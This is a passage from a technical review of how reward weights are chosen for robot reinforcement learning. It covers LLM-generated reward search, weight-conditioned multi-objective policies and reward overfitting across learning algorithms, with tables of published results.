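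They tested it on two robots, the four-legged ANYmal-D and the two-legged Cassie, on flat and rough ground. Each method could try 72 rewards per task, all written by the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7. The score combined the error in following velocity commands with a penalty for falls. Training and testing one reward took 67 to 114 minutes on average, depending on the task. ANYmal-D on rough ground took the longest, with 72 rewards adding up to 137 hours of runs.

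ARBO took an early lead over five other search methods and kept it, but the others achieved most of the same gain by the end. Li and colleagues plot the locomotion scores without printing them, so the size of the lead is hard to state. For ten tasks with two simulated hands, where each method could try 128 rewards, they give exact success rates:

| Method | What the next rewards build on | Mean success rate |
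|---|---|---|
| ARBO | Anything in the records, including failures | 0.918 |
| Eureka | The best reward in the last batch | 0.792 |
| ShinkaEvolve | A high-scoring reward and up to two others | 0.741 |
| RF-Agent | Up to four rewards from a search tree | 0.707 |
| REvolve | One or two rewards from an elite group | 0.655 |
| *R* | The best reward so far, or a cross between two | 0.640 |

ARBO's success rate is 30% higher than the average of the other five methods and 16% higher than Eureka's. REvolve was the strongest published method in BIRD but came fifth here, so the ranking depends heavily on the tasks and set-up.

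The comparison held the number of training runs equal but not the amount of language-model computation. ARBO's agent processed about 177,000 tokens (pieces of text) for each reward, 45 times as many as Eureka. The extra computation matters little when each training run takes an hour. A more serious limitation is that all the searches used one training seed. Li and colleagues retrained the winning rewards with five other seeds, which tests those rewards but doesn't show whether a second search would find equally good ones. ARBO also needs a capable model, and made almost no progress with one that lacked step-by-step reasoning.

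The locomotion score also leaves out torque, jerky steps and posture, so the highest-scoring reward could still produce a gait unsuitable for a real robot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that text records can miss unnatural movement.

### New terms or new weights?

None of the comparisons so far shows whether the gains came from weights, because the language model could change every part of the reward at once. Ma and colleagues also tested *Language to Rewards*, an earlier method in which a language model only sets the parameters of terms that people have written. They gave it the terms of the original human rewards where possible. It performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones, even compared with Eureka's first round, before any feedback. So having a model choose the numbers did not make up for the limited choice of terms. But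 the method could not revise its numbers after training, so this is a weak test of what tuning could achieve.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human reward. On every task they tried, the result was better than both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, much of the gain would come from changing the weights and forms of terms, although Eureka could also add terms in this experiment.

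Yang and colleagues more cleanly separate choosing the terms, which the language model does, from setting the weights and other constants, such as kernel widths, which Bayesian optimisation does. When they ran Eureka for comparison, its performance got worse during the search on 23% of one group of tasks. In 75% of these cases, the language model had changed only the numbers. On some tasks, the model kept switching between the same few settings.

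Yang and colleagues' most detailed example is a simulated hand that has to turn an object. A policy trained with the human-written reward scores 1. Over four rounds in which it changed only numbers, Eureka scored 1.045, 0.898, 1.019 and 0.955. Yang and colleagues' method started at 0.929. Replacing a distance term with a velocity term raised its score to 1.583, and tuning the numbers then brought the total improvement to 102.5%, or a score of about 1.88. The new term accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain and the tuning for one-third. This is a single example that the researchers chose, and the new term also came with a new weight, so the split is approximate.

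They also replaced the Bayesian optimiser with a language model that only tuned the numbers. With the same number of simulations, this version did worse than the full method. This result is the most direct evidence here against using language models to set weights, although they used DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. Across all 35 tasks, the full method also clearly beat Eureka. On 20 two-handed tasks, it succeeded 67.5% of the time, against Eureka's 46.6%.

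Tuning the numbers in a model-written reward can help even if the terms never change. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) found that updating the parameters of such rewards during training consistently produced better policies than keeping them fixed. But fitting the numbers in a separate step does not guarantee success. *R* also does this, and it came last in the comparison by Li and colleagues, who had to rebuild it from the paper because its code was not public.

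Most of this evidence comes from manipulation tasks. Khandelwal and Gupta's agent-run campaign is still the closest test of a language model as a weight tuner for a walking robot with a dozen penalties, but the differences between its runs were too small to separate from chance. An engineer who combines the two approaches has to run both, because each new set of terms needs its own search for weights. Yang and colleagues allow about ten training runs per set as a baseline. Li and colleagues report 72 minutes per run for ANYmal on flat ground, so ten runs would take about 12 hours for each set of terms the model proposes. A reward with 12 weights would probably need more than ten runs.

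## Can the weights be chosen after training?

Hand tuning, numerical optimisers and language models all require training a new policy to test each new set of weights. A weight-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input, alongside the joint angles and the operator's command. The engineer can then change the weights while the robot is moving and see the effect. Researchers have done this on real robots with two to seven weights. Longer rewards have too many terms to give each its own input weight, so researchers sort the terms into groups, and someone still has to set the weights inside each group before training.

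### One policy for many sets of weights

The method is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. Instead of adding up the reward, the simulator returns a reward vector, a list with one number per objective:

r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₘ)

An objective can be one reward term or the sum of several. The weights are zero or positive and usually add up to one. At the start of each episode, the training code draws a new random set of weights for each simulated robot and keeps it until the episode ends. With thousands of robots in parallel, some train mainly for speed and others for smoothness. The policy receives the weights as an input, so it learns to move differently for each set.

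The critic predicts a separate return for each objective, so a change of weights doesn't by itself make its predictions wrong. For any set of weights w, training then aims at the highest value of

J·w = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₘJₘ

where Jᵢ is the expected discounted return on objective i.

PPO needs a single advantage for each action, so the program multiplies each objective's advantage by its weight and adds the results. The effect of a weight depends on whether the advantages are normalised before or after this step. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) normalises the weighted sum, while *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) normalises each objective's advantages before weighting them. If the advantages for tracking vary ten times as much as those for smoothness, equal weights give tracking ten times the influence of smoothness in *AMOR* but give both the same influence in *PCHC*.

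### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Each policy on the front can improve on one objective only by getting worse on another. An ideal weight-conditioned policy would reach a different point on this front for each set of weights.

Some Pareto fronts have points that no weighted sum can reach. Suppose a robot is commanded to walk at 1 m/s while a person holds it back. One objective rewards following the command, and the other rewards yielding to the person, which here means standing still. Both use an exponential kernel with s² = 0.25.

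| Steady speed | Following the command | Yielding to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0 m/s | 0.02 | 1.00 |

None of these speeds dominates another. But walking at 0.5 m/s earns 0.37 under any weights that add up to one, while the better of the other two speeds always earns at least 0.51. So no set of weights selects 0.5 m/s, because it lies in a dent in the front, and a front with such dents is called non-convex. If the kernels were wider, with s² = 1, walking at 0.5 m/s would earn 0.78 on both objectives, and equal weights would select it.

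The robot could also fill the dent by alternating between full speed and standing still, which averages 0.51 on both objectives, but hardly anyone would want it to walk that way.

*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) lists these unreachable points among the limitations of its method. Hand-tuned weighted sums have the same limitation. Constraints like those of Kim and colleagues can avoid it. For example, if the robot has to score at least 0.37 for yielding, half speed follows the command best among the steady speeds that meet this requirement. Alegre and colleagues consider the front typically convex in robot control, and if they are right, little is lost. Still, when a small change in a weight makes a robot switch from walking to standing, the weighted sum may be skipping usable gaits in between.

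### AMOR

Alegre and colleagues, most of them at Disney Research, trained AMOR policies to copy human motion-capture recordings. One policy controls a simulated humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom, and the other controls a two-legged robot with 20, which they also built. The reward has 13 terms in seven groups. Each policy receives one weight per group, while the scales within each group stay fixed.

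| Objective | Terms | Scale, simulated humanoid | Scale, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body | Joint positions | 1 | 7 |
| Lower body | Joint positions | 1 | 7 |
| Ankles | Joint positions | 1 | 7 |
| Hands and feet | Position, orientation, velocity | 1 each | 1 each |
| Body orientation | Orientation | 1 | 1 |
| Body velocity | Linear, angular | 1 each | 2 each |
| Smoothness | Torque | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
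| | Change in action | 0.00001 | 1.5 |
| | Change in that change | 0.00001 | 0.45 |
| | Joint acceleration | 0.000001 | 0.0000025 |

Each objective also includes the same bonus for staying upright. Since the weights add up to one, the robot earns the full bonus whichever weights are chosen, so falling over never becomes attractive.

For each policy, Alegre and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated characters in parallel on one graphics card for about five days. They then tested the humanoid with 8,192 random sets of weights on three motions: idling, walking and dancing. No set's result dominated another's. The weights therefore trade one objective against another, but this test can't show whether a policy trained for a single set of weights would do better.

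The AMOR paper compares its method with an ordinary PPO policy trained with all seven weights equal. The PPO policy learned faster than AMOR and still had a higher total reward when training ended. The paper plots this gap without giving a number, and the researchers expect it to shrink with longer training. The comparison covers only one set of weights, so the gap at more extreme settings is unknown.

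On the physical robot, they first tried a dance with equal weights. The joints shook much more than in simulation, and raising the smoothness weight reduced the shaking. (Real robots typically need much heavier smoothness weights than simulated ones.)

They then tuned the weights for a double pirouette, which an earlier fixed-weight controller could not perform. No single set of weights worked for the whole motion. The robot needed a high velocity weight at the start to build up enough spin, and a higher smoothness weight at the end to come out of the turn. They found these settings in about a day of trials on the robot, whereas retraining would have taken five days for each new set. They report no success rate for the pirouette, so the result shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

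### Changing the weights during a motion

Alegre and colleagues also trained a second, high-level policy to choose AMOR's weights. It observes the humanoid and the recorded motion, and outputs seven weights that sum to one. AMOR, the low-level policy, then acts on these weights with its network frozen. PPO trains the high-level policy with a reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell simulated movement from recorded movement. When they tried to train the low-level policy directly on the discriminator's reward, it collapsed into a narrow range of behaviour.

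The high-level policy reduced the average joint error from 10.02° with equal weights to 9.55°, across 80,000 test episodes of 30 seconds each. A separate discriminator also scored the movement as more realistic. But equal weights are an easy baseline to beat, and tuning a single fixed set of weights might have brought as much improvement.

The chosen weights often fit the motion. The velocity weight rose as the humanoid began to spin, and the tracking weights peaked at two punches. But the weights also depend on the discriminator, so they may not show the true priorities of each movement. When the discriminator judged 2 frames at a time instead of 30, the high-level policy put more weight on velocity and less on the lower body and feet.

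*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) tests changing weights on a harder task. A Unitree Go2 carried loose, stacked boxes on a flat board over slopes and steps. The reward has 17 terms for locomotion and 6 for the boxes. The policy receives one weight for each group, and a second network updates both weights every 0.08 seconds using the robot's ordinary motion sensors.

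On one slope, the weight on the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still and 0.5 to 0.7 when it started walking on flat ground. It rose to about 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down.

With the weight-conditioned policy, the real Go2 completed 68 of 80 trials, compared with 54 of 80 with a policy trained on fixed weights. That difference is too large to attribute to chance variation in the trials. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, however, because the weight-conditioned policy was also trained with twice as many simulated robots and a different penalty for dropping a box.

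Namura and colleagues made a better comparison in simulation by running the same weight-conditioned policy with different constant weights and picking the best setting for each combination of terrain and number of boxes. The policy succeeded in 73.8% of trials with these constant weights, compared with 69.9% when a network changed the weights automatically. Using the network avoided the search for a good setting, but changing the weights during a run gave no advantage over well-chosen constants.

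### Humanoids that yield, stride or resist

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) address a conflict like the one in the example above. A humanoid should follow its velocity command but also yield when a person guides it by hand. They multiply the person's force by a constant to convert it into a velocity, so that each goal gets its own velocity kernel. All the other reward terms form a third objective, regularisation.

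The weights for tracking and yielding always add up to 2. The training code draws a new tracking weight between 0 and 2 for each episode, and draws the regularisation weight between 1 and 2. The robot, an adult-sized Booster T1, has no force sensor for this task, so a network estimates the force from recent movement.

With all the weight on yielding, a person could move the real robot with a pull of about 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water. With the baseline policy, the pull had to be more than 25 N and often exceeded the force gauge's 30 N limit. When the robot was commanded to walk in one direction and someone pulled it sideways, weights of 1.5 for tracking and 0.5 for yielding made it walk diagonally.

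The baseline was stiff, as expected, because it never received a reward for yielding. The advantage in force comes from the added reward term and doesn't prove that the weights had to be adjustable. More surprisingly, under simulated pushes of 40 N, the weight-conditioned policy with all the reward weight on tracking stayed upright in 90% of 20 trials, compared with 45% for the baseline. Learning to yield may have made the policy steadier even when it wasn't supposed to yield.

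Leng and colleagues also plot how the robot shifts from tracking to yielding as the weights change. The curve is smooth, with no sign of the sudden switch that narrow kernels would cause, but they smoothed the values before plotting, which could hide small jumps.

PCHC, the system by Li and colleagues, trains the Unitree G1 humanoid on two tasks, each with two competing objectives. The objectives are long strides and resistance to pushes for walking, and low energy use and resistance to pushes for getting up after a fall. The other rewards, including one for natural movement, keep fixed weights. The policy blends the outputs of five small networks with a formula based on the weights of the two objectives. The table shows results from 1,000 parallel simulations per setting.

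| Weight on resisting pushes | Getting up: average energy (J) | Getting up: stayed standing after strong pushes | Walking: stride (m) | Walking: deviation from path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 463 | 62% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 481 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 518 | 76% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 583 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 666 | 97% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Fixed-weight baseline | 550 | 69% | 0.59 | 0.46 |

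Each measure changes steadily with the weight, but not in equal steps. For getting up, increasing the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 improves the success rate by 16 percentage points and raises energy use by 65 J. The next step adds less than 5 points and uses another 83 J. An engineer can see this from one table and choose 0.75. With fixed weights, producing the same table would take five training runs.

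At a weight of 0.5, PCHC beats the baseline on both measures of both tasks. But the baselines are earlier designs, so the gain may not come from the adjustable weights. Policies that Li and colleagues trained for one fixed set of weights each are a fairer comparison, and they performed about as well as PCHC at the same settings.

The tests on the real G1 agree with the simulation. With all the weight on saving energy, the robot got up with less effort but soon lost its balance when pushed. It withstood the same pushes when all the weight was on resistance. The paper gives no trial counts or measurements for the hardware.

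### Why the terms need groups

PCHC's blending formula works only for two objectives. More general methods can handle three or more, but they have to be trained across a space of weights that grows with each added objective.

Alegre and colleagues draw the weights uniformly from all sets that add up to one. For three objectives, these sets form a triangle. The part in which one particular weight exceeds one half is a smaller triangle with sides half as long, so it has a quarter of the area. For m objectives the space has m − 1 dimensions, and halving its size in every direction gives

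P(wᵢ > 0.5) = 0.5^(m−1)

| Objectives | Chance that a given weight exceeds one half | Expected number among 8,192 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4,096 |
| 3 | 25% | 2,048 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 128 |
| 12 | 0.05% | 4 |
| 20 | About two in a million | 0.016 |

With seven objectives, 128 of the 8,192 robots train with most of the weight on one objective, such as smoothness. With twenty, all 8,192 would have to start a new episode 64 times before one such case was likely. The policy would almost never train on settings in which one term dominates, so an engineer who chose one of them would be relying on the network's extrapolation from other settings.

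The training code could draw extreme weights more often, but it would then draw fewer balanced sets. The network doesn't have to train on every set, since it can generalise from similar ones, but nobody has shown that this works for twenty terms. Namura and colleagues expect difficulties with four or more objectives. AMOR worked with seven, perhaps partly because six of them reward accurate copying of a motion.

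Researchers therefore group the terms. Mousa and colleagues use three objectives for the Go2: tracking (two terms), stability (three) and efficiency (three). Within each group, they keep the weights Affonso and colleagues used for the same robot. Changing the objective weights from equal to 0.8 for tracking and 0.1 for each of the others makes tracking count eight times as much relative to torque. But the ratio between the torque and acceleration weights never changes, because both terms are in the same group. If the robot's torques are fine but its accelerations are too high, the engineer has to change a weight inside the group and train again.

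Three more terms, for foot air time, even use of the feet and joint posture, have fixed weights and don't belong to any group. Mousa and colleagues tested other ways of treating these terms in simulation. "Response to weights" in the table is the average rank correlation between an objective's weight and its result, where 1 means that raising the weight always improves the result.

| Treatment of the three terms | Falls | Response to weights |
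|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 6.0% | 0.74 |
| Removed | 13.1% | 0.64 |
| Placed inside the three objectives | 16.5% | 0.70 |
| Made a fourth objective | 21.8% | 0.45 |

Making these terms adjustable more than tripled the number of falls. A robot needs regular steps whatever the operator wants, so a low weight on them is seldom useful. Mousa and colleagues never train with a weight below 0.1, because a robot with no weight on tracking would get little reward for learning to walk. This minimum also limits the number of objectives. Because the weights sum to 1, ten objectives would each need a weight of exactly 0.1.

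Even with equal weights, the grouped reward differs from the ordinary sum. Each objective has a weight of one third, while the three fixed terms keep their full weight, so the fixed terms count three times as much relative to the objectives as they would in the ordinary sum.

A group's terms can also fail to do everything its name implies. On the real Go2, moving from equal weights to the efficiency setting cut energy per metre by 18% when the robot followed the same recorded commands. The tracking setting reduced the position error by 24% but increased the velocity error from 0.444 to 0.493 m/s, even though the tracking terms reward velocity tracking. Mousa and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive responses to changes in the command. With five trials per setting, the increase could be partly chance, but an engineer should still measure each input's effect on the robot rather than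 rely on its name.

### The price of adjustable weights

A weight-conditioned policy has to learn many behaviours with one network, so it should need more training or do slightly worse at any one setting of the weights, though the evidence for this is mixed.

| Study | Objectives | Training | Quality at a fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alegre and colleagues | 7 | About 5 days; slower than ordinary PPO | Lower total reward than PPO at equal weights |
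| Mousa and colleagues | 3 | About as fast as one fixed-weight policy | Higher total at equal weights; worse than a specialist on stability |
| Namura and colleagues | 2 | Twice as many simulated robots and graphics cards | Close to four fixed-weight policies |
| Li and colleagues (PCHC) | 2 | 12,000 iterations on one graphics card | Comparable to fixed-weight policies |

Unexpectedly, Mousa and colleagues' policy did better at equal weights than a policy of the same design trained only for that setting. Its scores on the three objectives add up to 10.5, compared with 9.3, and it fell in 7.4% of tests, compared with 11.0%. They suggest that practising many trade-offs exposes the policy to a wider range of behaviour, but they haven't tested this explanation. The averages also come from only a few training runs. Their specialist for stability still scored better on that objective, at −1.92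 compared with −2.25.

Part of the adjustable range may also be useless. In Namura and colleagues' tests, settings with a reward weight below 0.4 on the boxes often made the robot drop them and did worse on both objectives. The policy had spent about 40% of its training episodes on those settings.

Whether a weight-conditioned policy is worth the extra training depends on how many weight settings the engineer wants to try. If training it takes as much computation as training two ordinary policies, as in Namura and colleagues' case, it saves computation from the third setting onwards. For a robot whose weights already work, it adds computation and may slightly reduce quality.

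A weight-conditioned policy also makes automated search much faster, because an optimiser can score a new set of weights by running the finished policy for a few minutes instead of training for hours. It can do this in simulation or on the real robot. The engineer could then train an ordinary policy with the best weights found, to recover any quality lost by learning to handle many weightings. None of these studies reports trying this step, so it is unclear whether weights that work well as an input to the policy also work well in a fixed reward.

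## Do weights tuned with one learning algorithm suit another?

Weights tuned with one learning algorithm often don't suit another. An engineer who tunes weights by training policies with PPO fits them to PPO and its settings as well as to the task. In a small gridworld, the rewards that worked well under one algorithm or setting were nearly unrelated to those that worked well under another. The evidence from robots is thinner and more mixed. Seven simulated legged robots learned to walk when trained with another algorithm using weights designed for PPO, but in a different study a humanoid's gait became unusable.

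### Reward overfitting

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this problem reward overfitting. They define a learning context as a learning algorithm, its hyperparameters (such as the learning rate) and the environment. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a context if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better across a wider range of contexts:

in the context used for tuning: M(r₁) > M(r₂)

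on average over the wider range: M(r₁) < M(r₂)

M(r) is the average task metric of policies trained with the reward r. The definition depends on which contexts the wider range includes. Someone who will only use PPO with the same settings is unaffected if the reward fails with every other algorithm.

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares, with food in one random corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, an agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. Eating removes hunger for one step, and the task metric is the number of steps without hunger.

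The reward consists of four numbers, one for each state of the agent: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Setting them to [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, gives the task metric, which is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry. Other numbers can speed up learning, for example by giving the agent some credit for drinking.

### How rankings change with the context

Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each number in the reward and removed combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return from every action in every situation. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained again and compared how the rewards ranked.

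They tested 107 human-written rewards with the slower neural-network methods. DDQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning, and A2C is a close relative of PPO.

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which uses the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The last column converts it into the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way, ignoring ties.

| Contexts compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
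|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
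| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

A reward that beat another at a discount factor of 0.99 had only slightly more than a 50% chance of also beating it at 0.8. Results were most similar for PPO and A2C, the only pair of algorithms with a statistically significant correlation. The best reward for both was [0, 0, 1, 1].

With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents using DDQN spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while agents using A2C spent an average of 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the difference was extreme, so they trained 30 new agents with each algorithm to check the result. The gap shrank but remained large, at about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

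The correlations probably overstate the problem for someone who cares only about the final policy. The score counts the steps without hunger over all of training, so a reward that teaches a perfect policy slowly gets a low score. Random variation between runs also pulls rank correlations towards zero. Booth and colleagues don't report how well two rankings from the same context agree, which would show the highest correlation one could expect.

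The follow-up tests are more encouraging. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In 1,000 new runs per setting, it did about as well at 0.5 as the top-ranked reward there, and clearly better at 0.8 than the top-ranked reward there (about 107,000 steps against 88,000). The top-ranked rewards at 0.5 and 0.8 had probably been lucky, since each was the best of 5,196 rewards tested in only ten runs apiece. The same reward did worse when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, with about 54,000 steps against 77,000 for the best reward at that rate. So one reward can work in several contexts even when the overall rankings are nearly unrelated, but finding it takes tests in more than one context.

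### How experts overfit

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, 12 of them most recently for a robotics task. Of the 24, 92% had refined their reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward, and so from numbers chosen in another learning context. When results stopped improving before they were satisfactory, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters. Six had judged their rewards by plotting the return, although the return changes whenever the reward does.

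To watch this process, the researchers gave 30 people an hour each to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Most were PhD students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and the hyperparameters, and tried about four rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, but 97% of participants added guidance to the reward.

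The researchers then retrained agents with every reward that the participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had tried an earlier reward that beat their final one by at least 20,000 steps under at least one algorithm. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

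This test uses a loose definition of overfitting. The threshold of 20,000 steps works out to only 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. Someone with three earlier rewards also had nine chances to be counted as overfitting, including under algorithms they never used. A stricter measure in the paper's appendix averages each reward's score over the three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted.

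### Rating states one at a time

Some participants made a more basic mistake and wrote a reward for the wrong task. The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the true metric. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

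The main cause was that people rated each state by how good it seemed. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1; being only hungry is not too bad, so it gets a small positive number. But the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, and an agent can collect that small reward repeatedly.

One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. In the hardest 4 × 4 layout, the food is nine steps away. Walking there earns 9 × 0.5, eating for about ten steps until thirst returns earns 10 × 1, and walking back thirsty loses 9 × 0.05. The trip earns 14.05 over 28 steps, or 0.50 per step. The agent also has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food, which lowers the average, so it earns more by staying at the water. When the food is three steps away, an uninterrupted trip earns 0.71 per step,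 and the agent goes to eat.

This participant had even said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Only 30% of participants made any remark like this, while 83% rated states individually. A velocity kernel makes the same mistake possible because it also rewards a robot for standing still.

### From the gridworld to robots

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain, Hungry Thirsty. Its reward has four numbers, which leave less room for overfitting than a dozen weights would. It also has an undisputed metric, while people disagree about what makes a good walk. On the other hand, robot engineers vary their training setup less. Most use PPO with a discount factor near 0.99, and nobody trains a walking robot with a discount factor of 0.5. The gridworld results therefore show that reward overfitting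 happens, but not how severe it is for a robot.

There are good reasons to expect some of it when an engineer replaces PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) or TD3. Unlike PPO, both are off-policy algorithms, meaning that they store old experience and reuse it. SAC also adds a bonus for random actions:

objective per step = r + α × randomness of the policy

If α is fixed, doubling every weight halves the relative size of this bonus, so the robot explores less. The overall size of the weights therefore matters, whereas with PPO roughly only their ratios do. Most current versions adjust α automatically, which should remove much of this effect. Larger weights can also push returns outside the preset range that some off-policy critics can represent.

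The discount factor often changes along with the algorithm. Sabatini and colleagues used 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for SAC. Their humanoid weights give a penalty of 200 for a fall and a reward of 1 per step for perfect velocity tracking. The discounted total of that tracking reward is about 100 under PPO and 33 under SAC. If the code scales both terms alike, the fall penalty is twice the tracking total under PPO and six times the total under SAC, even though the weights are the same.

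### PPO's weights under other algorithms

Sabatini and colleagues deliberately kept the PPO reward weights for all seven of their simulated robots and changed SAC instead. They limited actions to each joint's range, started with much less random movement, corrected how SAC handles episodes that run out of time, and let the critic learn from five steps of reward at once. With these changes, SAC matched PPO's total reward on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the two humanoids.

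The comparison doesn't show that the weights are the best ones for SAC. It is based on total reward, and the G1's high rewards did not always go with natural motion, so Sabatini and colleagues suggest that the reward design may need another look.

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated G1 with PPO and with FastTD3, a version of TD3 for thousands of parallel robots. When FastTD3 produced a poor gait on the existing reward, they increased the penalty weights, then tried the new reward with PPO as well.

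| Algorithm | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Slow to learn, and walks too slowly |
| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for a real robot | Smoother, stable walk |

The comparison by Seo and colleagues is the most direct robot evidence of reward overfitting. Each reward worked with its own algorithm and failed with the other, so neither was better with both. But the comparison covers only one robot, and Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye. They don't give the new weights or a measure of smoothness.

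They also don't test why the algorithms need different penalties. FastTD3 may find more of the movements that a reward allows, including violent ones that PPO never discovers, and so need heavier penalties to rule these out. PPO may respond to the same penalties by moving less, as robots often do early in training.

*Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) is consistent with the idea that off-policy algorithms exploit a reward more fully than on-policy ones. With the same objective, policies trained with TD3 and SAC ran about 100 metres in 10 seconds, while PPO policies ran about 60 metres with shorter strides. PPO also took 36 to 48 hours to train, compared with around 12 for TD3 and SAC. However, FastTD3 was the project's default algorithm, so the objective was probably developed using it, and PPO might have done better with weights tuned for it.

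A simpler reward may transfer more easily between algorithms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, nearly the same reward worked for PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC on two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1. The reward has fewer than ten terms, and its penalties grow as the robots stay upright for longer. That schedule may have kept PPO from learning to walk too slowly.

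However, the team had also retuned the algorithms, for example by cutting FastTD3's largest exploration noise from 0.4 to 0.05. The learning curves show only how well the robots followed the commanded speed, so we can't tell from them whether all three algorithms produced equally good gaits.

It isn't always clear whether a comparison of learning algorithms kept the weights fixed. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes with their version of SAC and in about three hours with PPO. Training it to climb stairs took about four hours with their version and nearly 20 with PPO. The main text says that both algorithms used identical reward coefficients, but the appendix lists separate ones. For instance, velocity tracking has a weight of 2.0 for FlashSAC and 1.5 for PPO, and feet air time has a weight of 1.0 for FlashSAC and 0.25 for PPO.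 If the appendix is right, some of the difference in training time may come from the weights.

### Fair comparisons between algorithms

If a researcher tunes the weights with PPO and then uses them to test a new algorithm, the new algorithm starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues point out that the same bias affects ablations. If someone tunes a reward for an algorithm with a new component and gets worse results after removing the component, the component may be useful, or the reward may fit the complete algorithm better.

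Using the same reward for every algorithm makes total reward comparable, which is presumably why most benchmarks do it, but it doesn't remove the bias toward the algorithm the weights were tuned with. Seo and colleagues kept the PPO-tuned reward for all their benchmark comparisons with FastTD3, and warn that total reward may not reflect whether a policy is useful in practice.

A fairer test tunes the weights separately for each algorithm, with the same tuning budget, and compares the policies on a shared task metric. The budget can be measured in runs or in hours. At the speeds Kim and colleagues report for flat ground, an engineer could try nine sets of weights with FlashSAC in the time PPO needs for one, but a comparison with equal numbers of runs would ignore this advantage. Equal hours make more sense for someone choosing an algorithm for a project, and equal runs for someone studying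 how well the algorithms learn.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn. For a robot, the first would be a set of task metrics that stays the same for every algorithm. The weights would be part of the second and, like the learning rate, could be tuned separately for each algorithm.

### Tuning weights and hyperparameters together

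If good weights depend on the hyperparameters, tuning the two in sequence may miss the best combination. Chiang and colleagues tuned in sequence, searching for a reward first and then for network sizes.

In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) began by mapping how the best reward weights in Lunar Lander depend on PPO's hyperparameters. For each pair of one reward weight and one hyperparameter, they tried 100 values of each and averaged ten training runs per combination. The best weight on distance from the landing pad changed strongly with the hyperparameters, and the best weight on velocity changed less. The best weight on tilt hardly changed and was mostly near zero.

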